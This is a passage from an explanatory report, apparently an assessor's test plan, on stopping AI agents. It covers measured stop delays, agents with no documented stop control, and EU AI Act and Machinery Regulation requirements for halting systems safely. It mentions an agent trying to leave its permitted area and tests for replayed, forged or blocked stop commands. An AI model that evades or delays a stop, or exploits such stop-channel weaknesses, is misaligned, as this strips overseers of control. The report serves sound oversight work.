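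The few available figures on speed range from milliseconds to most of a minute. In Crewroom, the process took about 30 seconds to exit after Ctrl-C because it waited for the command to finish. In another test, a command with a three-second limit held up the agent for 45 seconds. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware design can, within milliseconds, quarantine an agent that tries to leave its permitted area. That is a manufacturer's claim, and an assessor should ask for measurements of the time from the click to the agent's last action.

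*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), reviewed public information on 30 widely used agents and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option, and some business platforms let an operator stop all agents at once but not individual ones. Staufer and colleagues did not test the controls.

Evidence from real incidents is also discouraging. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify reports of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where somebody could have stopped an agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority.

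### What an assessor can demand under EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and migration, as well as certain safety components of regulated products. The rule would usually not cover an agent that tidies a company's customer records.

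The requirement does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed it. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to a European Parliament summary, the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards are in place. Until the requirement applies, a customer can still demand the same evidence in a contract.

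The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies sooner, from 20 January 2027, and matters when an agent controls a physical machine, such as a robot arm. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. A stop command that an outsider could alter therefore needs a MAC or signature as well as a CRC.

Neither law prescribes the tests in this plan, but an assessor can ask for their results as evidence.

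| Requirement | Evidence to request | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e): a person can bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A definition of the safe state, a list of people who may stop the system, stopping times, and results of the long-action and blocked-channel tests | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9: protection against corruption | Results of the corruption and forged-tag tests, a list of safety-critical software, and records of changes to it | 20 January 2027 |
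| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1: the control system withstands foreseeable malicious attempts, and nothing prevents a stop once somebody has ordered it | Results of the replay, blocked-channel and flooding tests, and a log of software versions and interventions | 20 January 2027 |

The AI Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to include dated and signed test reports, so an assessor can ask for the original results instead of a statement that the stop function works.

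The provider has to define the safe state before testing, because otherwise any halt could count as a success. For an agent that transfers money between banks, a halt that leaves the money in neither account should not count as a safe state. Perez objects that the Act doesn't settle what a safe state is, who may stop a system and when, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

The supporting standard for machinery is nearly finished. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the catalogue entry for draft standard EN 50742, shows that national bodies finished commenting on 27 February 2026. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, reports that the standard has since reached its final draft. The standard covers section 1.1.9 and the related parts of 1.2.1, but not the safety of control systems, so complying with it would not show that a stop function works.

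A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Until that happens for EN 50742, manufacturers have to justify their protection against corruption in another way. Those that build AI into machines also need to check how the two laws apply together, because SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the amendments.
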